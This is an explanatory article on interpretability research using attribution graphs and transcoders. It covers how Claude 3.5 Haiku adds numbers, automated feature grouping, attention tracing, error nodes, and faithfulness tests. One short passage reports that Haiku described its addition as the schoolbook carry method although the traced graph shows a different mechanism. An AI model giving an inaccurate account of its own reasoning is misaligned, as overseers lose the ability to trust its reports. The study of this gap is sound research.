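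### Why nobody measured the final diagrams

After grouping, Ameisen and colleagues choose which boxes to show. They deliberately did not measure whether the diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features. Lindsey and colleagues report that such features usually make up a large fraction of a graph. On addition prompts, many of them only make the model more likely to output some number, without helping to determine which one.

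A diagram without these features would fail a sufficiency test even if everything in it were correct, so a low score would be hard to interpret. But leaving them out also means that there is no accuracy figure to report alongside the number of boxes. The IOI circuit has 26 heads and recovers 87% of a logit difference, while no comparable figure can be given for the diagram of "DAG" or of "36+59=".

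Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing families of prompts and excluding the features active on all of them, which may make the test fairer. Resample ablation with a corrupted prompt such as "36+52=" would have a similar effect, and would test only how well the addition diagram explains the choice of 95 over 88.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The labels on the boxes are most precise for addition. Ameisen and colleagues could run the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99 and plot each feature's activation for every pair. The plot completely describes when the feature is active within this set of problems. For example, a feature for numbers ending in 6 appears as evenly spaced stripes, and a feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line.

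In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works out the last digit of the answer and its approximate size separately.

| | Features for the two numbers | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | ends in 6; ends in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | about 30; about 59 | about 36 plus about 60 | about 92 |

Any feature for a sum requires the lookup features as an intermediate step, and they act like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues also draw a path whose precision is between those of the two paths listed in the table. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output. Neither an approximate size of 92 nor a last digit of 5 is enough to identify the sum, but together they are, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

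To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features in turn to the negative of its original activation and measured what changed. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path all the way to the sum but left the features for approximate size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The first digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself.

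Under that interpretation, reversing the features for "ends in 9" instead should give 92, because 6+6=12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the specific wrong digits. The stronger evidence is that the two paths can fail separately. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the later features on that path without affecting the last-digit path. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the approximate size but had lost the last digit.

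Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers computed a graph for the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt. The model's explanation is shorter than any diagram, but it describes the method taught in schools, not the one in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't written as a sum. One example was a list of references, where it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When they replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Five of the features in this graph were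 recognisable from the arithmetic graphs. A researcher who has already worked out what these features do can reuse the labels, so some of the effort of explaining one graph carries over to others.

### Other accounts of addition

Two other research groups have described how language models add. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and co-authors studied individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron recognises a pattern in the two numbers or in the result and promotes the answers that fit it. One might respond to results in a certain range, and another to results with a certain last digit. No single neuron computes the sum, but together they give the right answer the most support.

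Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same heuristics as CLT features. In their graphs, the feature for 6 and 9 directly promotes answers ending in 5, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. They add the connections between these features. Lookup features feed into features for approximate and exact properties of the sum, which feed into more precise ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the result a graph of heuristics.

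According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found a few directions in activation space that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainders can be represented as angles, like positions on a clock face. On a clock with ten positions, each step is 36°. The number 36 is at position 6, or 216°, and 59 is at position 9, or 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, or position 5. On a clock with a hundred positions, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is position 95.

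A model can add angles without ever computing them, because the cosine and sine of a sum follow from those of its parts:

```
cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β
```

The hundred-position clock could identify 95 on its own, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error gives a wrong answer. The ten-position clock separates last digits by 36° but doesn't distinguish 95 from 85. Together, the two clocks resemble the two paths in Haiku's graph. Ameisen and colleagues also describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method.

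The accounts don't match completely. Some important features in Haiku's graphs respond to numbers that start with 9 or with 95, a pattern that doesn't repeat and has no simple description in terms of angles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to their chosen directions, the model kept much of its performance but not all of it, and features like these may account for some of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues concede that CLT features may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. Some of their less important features are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, which they suspect are by-products of the periodic representation.

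The choice between these descriptions greatly affects the size of the explanation. A few clocks would replace many features if the exceptions were few enough to list separately.

### The features behind the boxes

The diagram for "36+59=" explains only one sum. To see how features interact across all two-digit sums, Ameisen and colleagues studied the direct weights between features, which measure how strongly one feature affects another through the residual stream, regardless of the prompt. They published an interactive map of the 2,931 features in 18L that are prominent on two-digit addition.

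18L is a different model from Haiku, the one in the diagram, but the two use similar kinds of features. 18L's features are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of these sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku. Far fewer than 2,931 features are active on any one sum. If the prompt has seven tokens, the average of 88 active features per token gives about 600 feature nodes, including those unrelated to arithmetic.

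An explanation with 2,931 features is very long compared with a few boxes, but it is shorter than a table of the sums of all pairs from 0 to 99, which needs 5,050 entries even if a+b and b+a share one. Most of the features belong to regular families, such as the lookup features for each pair of last digits, so a person wouldn't have to learn each one separately. Ameisen and colleagues report that most of the connections are interpretable once the map is restricted to features active on addition. But there are about 4.3 million pairs of features that could be connected.

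Labelling features was difficult even for addition. Before Ameisen and colleagues had the plots over all 10,000 sums, they labelled features by looking at text that activated them. They thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, because such sums usually followed it. They expect such errors to be worse in areas like refusals of harmful requests, where dozens of features have similar meanings and nobody can list all the inputs.

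### The time it takes to read a graph

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can sometimes spot a graph's main mechanisms in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. Checking it with interventions can take longer. In announcing the research, Anthropic estimated a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The estimates are compatible if Anthropic's includes some of the checking.

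Both apply to cases where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but add that this is hard to quantify. If the unsuccessful prompts took as long as the successful ones, each satisfying explanation would have taken four to eight hours, not counting any checking. The researchers may have given up on many of the unsuccessful prompts sooner.

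The published examples come from the quarter of prompts on which the method succeeded. Even for these, Lindsey and colleagues say that their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's announcement likewise says that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation" on short, simple prompts, but neither source gives a number. The completeness scores don't provide one either, because they are calculated before anyone interprets the features, so a feature raises the score whether or not anyone understands it.

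### Automated grouping

Several research teams have tried to automate the manual step. Patel and colleagues mention two methods that group units by behaviour. One, by Arora and co-authors, clusters neurons by their attribution profiles, which record how strongly each neuron is connected to the input and the output.

The other method for grouping features is probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo. A language model writes short probe sentences about concepts related to the original prompt, and the researchers record where each feature is active in them. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the sentences might be about Dallas, Texas and capital cities. A feature that is active on the word "Dallas" in every sentence goes into a Dallas group. One that is active on "is", just before the name of a capital, goes into a group for saying a capital. The groups are based on how features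 respond in controlled sentences, which is more direct evidence than a description of text that activates them. But the method can only find concepts that the probe sentences cover.

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method based on descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five pieces of text that activate it and from the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The same model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out those that seem irrelevant to the prompt. It assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, then merges or removes groups where necessary. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

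Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B. Their main test gives a language model a group's description and ten features, and the model has to pick the feature that belongs to the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 34 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 67% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 27 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 81% |
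| Automated, top 200 features | 89 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 82% |
| Automated, all features | 208 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93% |
| Random groups | | | | 22% |

The automated method's higher scores may reflect an easier test rather than better groups. The nine wrong options are features that the annotator left out of every group. The automated method goes through all the features, so the ones it leaves out are mostly irrelevant to the prompt and easy to rule out. People grouped only 34 features and left out many relevant ones, which makes the wrong options harder to rule out. In a second test, which used pieces of text instead of features, people scored 82% and the automated method scored 83%.

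The number of groups in a diagram is a poor guide to how many features took part in the computation. When the method grouped nearly eight times as many features, the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. This is partly because the language model was instructed to create new groups only rarely after the first 50 features, but people also ended up with six or seven groups.

The method did well on prompts with a known intermediate step. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model must first identify a state or country and then its capital. In 97 cases the automated diagram had a group for the right state or country. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method didn't group them, and in the third the features were missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right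 capital, and doubling the group's activation raised it.

At a few cents per graph, researchers can also search for interesting computations in bulk. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, which would take a person at least 1,000 hours by Lindsey and colleagues' estimate. Patel's group had another language model rate the graphs, looked at ten themselves and found two interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has several groups of features for rivers, though the text has not mentioned water. When sampled further, the model continues with "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it represented the river before naming it.

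The method clearly failed on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran it on about 200 addition problems and had a language model sort the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. Of these names, 65% referred to parts of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% to outputting a number. Only 12, under 1%, referred to any step of the addition. Yet on a sample of these graphs, language models picked the right feature for a group 87% of the time. A group of plus-sign features is easy to recognise, so it scores well even though it doesn't help explain how the model adds. These tests measure whether a group's features belong together, and a diagram made of perfectly coherent groups can still miss the mechanism.

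It is less clear how much the grouping contributed to the failure. Patel and colleagues expected to find the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues had described in Haiku, but Gemma-2-2B writes its answers one digit at a time. It has to predict only the "1" of 150 when given "60+90=". The sum's approximate size is usually enough for that first digit, so there is less reason for a feature like the one for 6 and 9 to appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also had to plot their features over every two-digit sum before they could label them correctly, while GPT-5 mini had five pieces of text for each feature.

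## Computation that attribution graphs leave out

Pruning and grouping discard parts of the full attribution graph, but even the full graph leaves out some of the model's computation. It doesn't show how attention patterns are computed, and it has no nodes for inactive features. Error nodes represent the parts of MLP outputs that the features fail to reconstruct. The number of nodes also depends on how finely the transcoder divides concepts.

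### Where the model looks

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, edges run from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another. It presumably did so because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt" and the prompt ends with "Aunt" again. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

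Haiku answers B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The attribution graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Both gaps arise because the local replacement model fixes every head's attention pattern, a simplification that Hanna and Ameisen still use in their 2026 work. A feature that only changes which tokens a head attends to therefore gets no edge for that effect, and it can have almost no influence in the graph even if the answer depends on it. In the graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

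They chose their published case studies partly to avoid this problem, and report many other prompts for which it made the graphs essentially useless.

### Why attention needs pairs of features

A head's attention score combines the residual stream at the current position, x_q, with the stream at another position, x_k. If each stream is a sum of feature directions v, multiplied by their activations a, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

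```
score = x_q · W_QK · x_k
      = Σ over query-side features i, Σ over key-side features j,
        of a_i · a_j · (v_i · W_QK · v_j)   + terms for biases and errors
```

W_QK is a fixed matrix for each head. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself. For a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, this gives about 300 million feature pairs. The earlier estimate for the full graph of a 20-token prompt in 18L was roughly one million edges.

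Listing the important query-side and key-side features separately would be much shorter, but it would not show which combinations matter. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features on the query side combine with key-side features for the token after "Mary", and query-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle combine with features of the same kind on the key side. The other two combinations, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contribute little.

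How much attention a head gives one position also depends on the scores at the other positions, so even the full set of pairs for two positions doesn't explain it. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score there is high or because the scores elsewhere are low. Completely explaining one head's pattern at the last token of a 20-token prompt would take up to 200,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions at other positions, but they still have to find the important ones by hand.

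### Tracing attention through feature pairs

In practice, researchers need only the pairs that matter for important edges. Kamath and colleagues therefore also compute head loadings, the contributions of individual heads to an edge. A researcher picks an edge, finds the heads that account for most of it, and lists the largest feature pairs in those heads.

Head loadings are hard to compute in a transcoder graph because information can pass through several heads between two features. If each layer has 12 heads and information can also skip them, there are 13 options per layer and 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes over five layers, even before counting the token positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder at every layer to break the residual stream into features. Edges then run only between neighbouring layers, so no route along an edge passes through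 more than one head. The disadvantages are that the effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear and that information the model only carries forward can need a new node at every layer.

The researchers could explain both earlier examples with this method. At the first "Sally", heads that attend from a name to the title before it bring in the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key side of selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

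This explanation is easy to state but involves many heads. Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get the effect. They suspect self-repair, because fewer than half as many heads were enough when they held the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed. The number of heads therefore depends on whether the test lets other parts of the model react, as it did for the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

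For the World War II question, the important heads attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active, which here are in the text of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to one of the other options. This mechanism explains how the model gets from the correct option to its letter, but it is less clear how the model determines that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

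A third example shows that it can matter which attention head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that represent whether the statement is correct get strong input from largely generic features on the word "banana", and differences in this input don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another group does when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

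The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When Haiku judges whether 18+5=23, features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interact with the "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model computes 23 and then compares it with the number in the question. The lookup features in the diagram for "36+59=" would not explain how the model checks a sum.

Similar analyses exist for open models. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traces how individual features help form an attention pattern. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses components of the model's weights, instead of features, to examine why a previous-token head from the IOI circuit attends from "went" back to "John". Among the components that are active only on some tokens, the strongest pairs each combine a key component for names with one of two query components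 for following a name. A few of the thousands of possible pairs may therefore be enough to describe what a head attends to, although the evidence comes from only one head on one prompt.

### Replacing the attention heads

Another approach is to replace attention heads with simpler learned units, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an early attempt at Anthropic that found some interpretable heads but ran into training problems. They then trained transcoders with 100,000 features that can move information between tokens by using weighted combinations of the original heads' attention patterns.

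When each feature was restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that the model spreads some attention behaviours over several heads, so the feature pairs of any one head may describe only part of a behaviour. But these transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they do not explain how the patterns arise.

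In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement that computes its own attention patterns. The replacement, called Lorsa, has thousands of small heads per layer, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one. Only the most active heads contribute at any token position. The last column of the table multiplies the number per layer by the number of layers.

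| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token in each layer | Active per token in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 4,096 |

For comparison, the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues has 360 active features per token in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model similar in size to Llama-3.1-8B. If every active Lorsa head became a node, attention would add about eleven nodes for every active MLP feature. Most of these nodes might be unimportant on a given prompt, as most MLP features are.

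The important part of the omitted computation can be small. On "36+62=", He, Wang and colleagues found that six Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three for each number, carry information about the numbers to the last position. For the first number, one head covers values from 27 to 43, another last digits from 4 to 6, and the third last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. The six heads account for how the two numbers reach the position where the model answers, but not for how it adds them.

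*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the graphs, whose nodes are transcoder features and Lorsa heads. For each Lorsa node, the website lists the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention, so a reader can see why information moved without every pair being drawn in the graph.

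Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention between tokens, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. They then compared attribution graphs of the two versions on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Accounting for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the output "small" took more than forty heads in the original version and five in the sparse one.

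Across ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of an average edge took 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the sparse, retrained model than in the original, and 16.1 times fewer combinations of a head and two token positions. Computing the heads' contributions to a graph's edges took several minutes instead of several hours. However, these savings apply to the retrained model, and a short explanation of its attention does not show that the original has one too.

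### What error nodes hide

Error nodes, like attention, can make a path in the graph stop too early. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, in a request obscured by misspellings and random capital letters. Haiku refused, and the researchers could see refusal features at the start of its answer. They could not trace those features back to the request, because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

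A CLT learns its features from ordinary text, where a string like "EtEIaFTxLRS" hardly ever occurs. The model's MLP blocks still produce an output for it, but the CLT is unlikely to have features that reconstruct that output well. Even on ordinary text, no CLT so far has been large enough to have a feature for every concept the model might represent.

Researchers know little about what error nodes contain. They can compute which later features an error node affects, but not what produced it, because it has no incoming edges. In the World War II example, the visible inputs to the "correct answer" features suggest that the model combines information about 1945 with information about the end of the war. The graph does not show the part of the computation that brings the two together across tokens.

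Error nodes also make node counts misleading, because each layer and token position has only one, however many concepts it covers. A graph of garbled text might therefore have fewer nodes than a graph of a clear sentence, because features explain less of the model's computation on the garbled text. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint study that error nodes are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

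Using the model's own neurons would remove these errors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph with all the neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. But Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 MLP blocks, or about 131,000 per token. A graph for 20 tokens would have about 2.6 million neuron nodes, many of them hard to interpret. A better or larger transcoder should need far fewer nodes, but nobody knows how many it would take to eliminate the errors.

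Reconstructing the MLP outputs more accurately doesn't always raise the replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues compared four types of CLT, and the JumpReLU version had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. They attribute this to its having more active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. So a higher score can come from a larger graph as well as from more accurate features.

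Explaining attention can make the errors worse. Kamath and colleagues considered two ways to combine attention features with transcoders, but in both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. This is one reason they trained autoencoders on the residual stream instead.

### Features that stayed inactive

A model's answer can also depend on a feature that was not active. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active when someone asks about an unknown person, such as the invented Michael Batkin. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name suppress them, and the model answers. The attribution graph for Michael Jordan contains the features that produce the answer, but not the "can't answer" features whose suppression allowed it.

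Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and gets an input of +3 from features that are active on any question. If the question contains an unknown name, the feature is active. If the name is known, another feature contributes −4, which brings the total to −1, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and has no node in the attribution graph.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to an attribution graph by hand, and its incoming edges will show what suppressed it. But its outgoing edges all have a weight of zero, so by the usual measure it has no influence on the output, and pruning would remove it again. To see why its inactivity matters, researchers have to ask what would have happened if it had been active.

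Adding every inactive feature is impractical. With Haiku's largest CLT, a 20-token prompt has 600 million possible feature nodes, of which about 4,700 are active. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by pairing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and considering only features active on at least one of them. If each prompt has 4,700 active features, this gives at most 9,400 candidates.

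This method works only if the researcher already suspects which difference matters. A comparison with Michael Batkin finds features that respond to unfamiliar names, but it wouldn't reveal that the model would have refused a more dangerous question about the same person. A circuit found by resample ablation also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Researchers can explore attribution graphs without a hypothesis, and this method gives up part of that advantage.

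Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. For the 20-token prompt, this could take thousands of extra runs. It would also miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because ablating only one of them would leave that feature inactive.

Studying connections across many prompts can still miss suppression between features. Researchers need to separate meaningful connections from accidental ones, and one way is to keep only connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely or never active together, so this filter would remove that important connection.

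### Feature splitting and absorption

The features that do appear in a graph may be too narrow. Haiku, for example, has many features for saying "during". Because of this feature splitting, the number of nodes in a graph of the same model depends partly on the size of the CLT. Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises, because different prompts may activate different features from the same family.

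A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about Chicago might contain a "US city" node, while one for New York would not. A researcher comparing the two graphs could wrongly conclude that the model treats New York differently.

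Researchers often can't tell whether narrow features come from the model or from the transcoder. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as in "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know whether the model combines these imperfect clues or the transcoder has split up a simpler representation. They also suspect that transcoders break up geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. That could be why addition graphs contain many lookup features and no sign of the clock-like representation of numbers that other researchers have found.

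The number of features left after pruning also depends on how sparse the transcoder was to begin with. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that the best transcoders for a given final size had roughly five to ten times as many active features per token as they wanted to keep. To keep 20 per token, for example, one would train a transcoder with 100 to 200 and prune it down to 20. A transcoder trained to have only 20 would give a graph of the same size that captures less of the computation.

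Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will need features at several levels of generality, so that a researcher could choose between one node for saying "during" and many nodes for its different contexts. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones, as a possible step. A graph of general features could be smaller, but a full account would still need the specific features wherever differences between contexts affect the answer.

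## Whether the graph shows the model's own mechanism

The error terms guarantee that a local replacement model matches the original on its prompt, whatever mechanism the CLT has learned. To test mechanistic faithfulness, researchers have to change an activation and see whether both models respond the same way.

### The same output from a different mechanism

A transcoder imitates a model's computation, but it can have readable features and a low error on its training data while computing its output in a different way from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which can take quite different steps and still return the same sorted list. He considers sparse autoencoders less risky in this respect because they only describe what a model's activations contain.

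Olah built a small one-layer network that turns each input number into its absolute value, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on this network normally learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to this input as a whole and produced all three nonzero outputs. This feature lowers the sparsity loss because one feature is active instead of three, but the network has no corresponding neuron.

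A small change to the repeated input reveals a mistake that the original output hides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the second input changes to 0.5, the network gives (1, 0.5, 1), but the feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph of the repeated input would also be too small, because it would show one feature in place of three separate computations.

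A transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the original model's, because the transcoder has to match the model's activations after every layer. Olah points out that two sorting algorithms forced to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. He also tried training the transcoder to match how each output responds to small changes in each input, which almost completely removed the extra feature from the toy example. He describes the work as preliminary, and he doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match these responses perfectly, because superposition probably adds small responses that aren't part of the mechanism.

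Readable features don't prove that the graph shows the model's own mechanism either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activate it. In many settings, these judgments scored about as high for the random copies as for the trained models, although the gap was wider in the smallest models.

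Features in the random copies tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also suggest that a random network may preserve sparse patterns already present in text, in which case the autoencoder would be describing the network correctly. They tested neither transcoders nor attribution graphs, but their result still means that clear labels on a graph's nodes are weak evidence that the nodes belong to a learned computation.

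### What a perturbation can test

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so they use a method called constrained patching:

1. Choose a feature, a new activation for it, and a range of layers.
2. Take the MLP outputs from the original run and, at each layer in the range, add the change in what the feature writes there.
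3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the model compute the later layers itself.

Adding the feature's output at every layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model what happens at layer 3 depends partly on layer 2. Changing layer 2 would already change layer 3, and adding the feature's output at layer 3 would change it again.

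Constrained patching can almost never refute some of the graph's predictions. Suppose the graph contains a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. The edge from A to B was calculated from A's output and the direction B responds to, with attention fixed. The experiment changes A's output and measures B through the same weights, so B is nearly certain to respond as predicted, and completely certain if the patching range ends at the layer where B reads its input. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard only the knock-on effects, here on C and the answer, as a real test.

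This also applies to the interventions on "36+59=". When the researchers reversed the features for numbers ending in 6, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was almost guaranteed to drop wherever a direct edge connected them to it. The later drop in the sum features and the change in the answer are much better evidence.

Holding the MLP outputs fixed also suppresses knock-on effects inside the range. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features at each layer and lets them respond. Ameisen and colleagues prefer not to use it to check edges, because each round of recomputing adds errors and so many features change that the experiment no longer isolates one mechanism.

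### How accurate the predictions were

Individual case studies can't show how often a graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests in their March 2025 paper. In one test, they took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in each graph, and recorded how much the later features changed. They patched three layers each time, starting at the layer where the ablated feature reads. They found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature in the graph and the measured effect. Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 when the two orders are identical.

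The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features most affect which others. But influence has no sign, so this test ignores whether one feature activates or suppresses another. A correlation of rankings also gives little information about the size of an effect. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges that the method was bound to confirm. In a test on the same number of prompts, influence was a better predictor of how much ablating a feature would change the model's output than the feature's direct edge to the output, and both were better than the feature's activation.

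A stricter test compares the whole local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both at a single token position, then compared how activations changed at each later layer. They tried changes in random directions, in directions that features respond to, and in the output of earlier features. They consider the last kind the most realistic.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the responses point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37° between them. If the error is relative to the squared size of the original model's response, predicting no response would give an error of 1. A prediction of the ideal length at an angle of 37° would still have an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error would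 come from the direction rather than the size.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation denominators cause the errors in size. The original model rescales the residual stream after a change, but the local replacement model keeps using the old scale.

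Larger CLTs reconstruct MLP outputs better, but their responses to changes were slightly less accurate in direction and further off in size. Single-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it grew slightly faster over the following layers in the largest single-layer transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs may be accurate only at a very coarse level. The case studies are consistent with this, because their tests required little precision. In most of them, the researchers changed a whole group of features and checked whether the activity of later groups rose or fell. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

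They also often had to make the changes unnaturally strong. Setting a group of features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. When they added a feature that had been inactive, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally reaches. In the "DAG" graph, reversing the single feature for putting an A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to set it to −5 times its original activation to get a clear effect.

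One cause is that constrained patching changes only what a feature writes within the chosen range, so the experiment misses part of the feature's effect. The number of features in the group also matters, since the group for words starting with D has six and needs a smaller change. Other features or error nodes may also carry some of the same information, in which case the change has to overcome their contribution. An effect at −5 therefore supports the direction of an arrow in the diagram but doesn't confirm its weight.

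### A shorter graph can be less faithful

CLTs make graphs shorter, but the shortening is not always justified. In 18L's graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from an input token to the output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. The CLT collapses the long chain of Copenhagen features. This loses nothing important if the model only repeats the same information from layer to layer.

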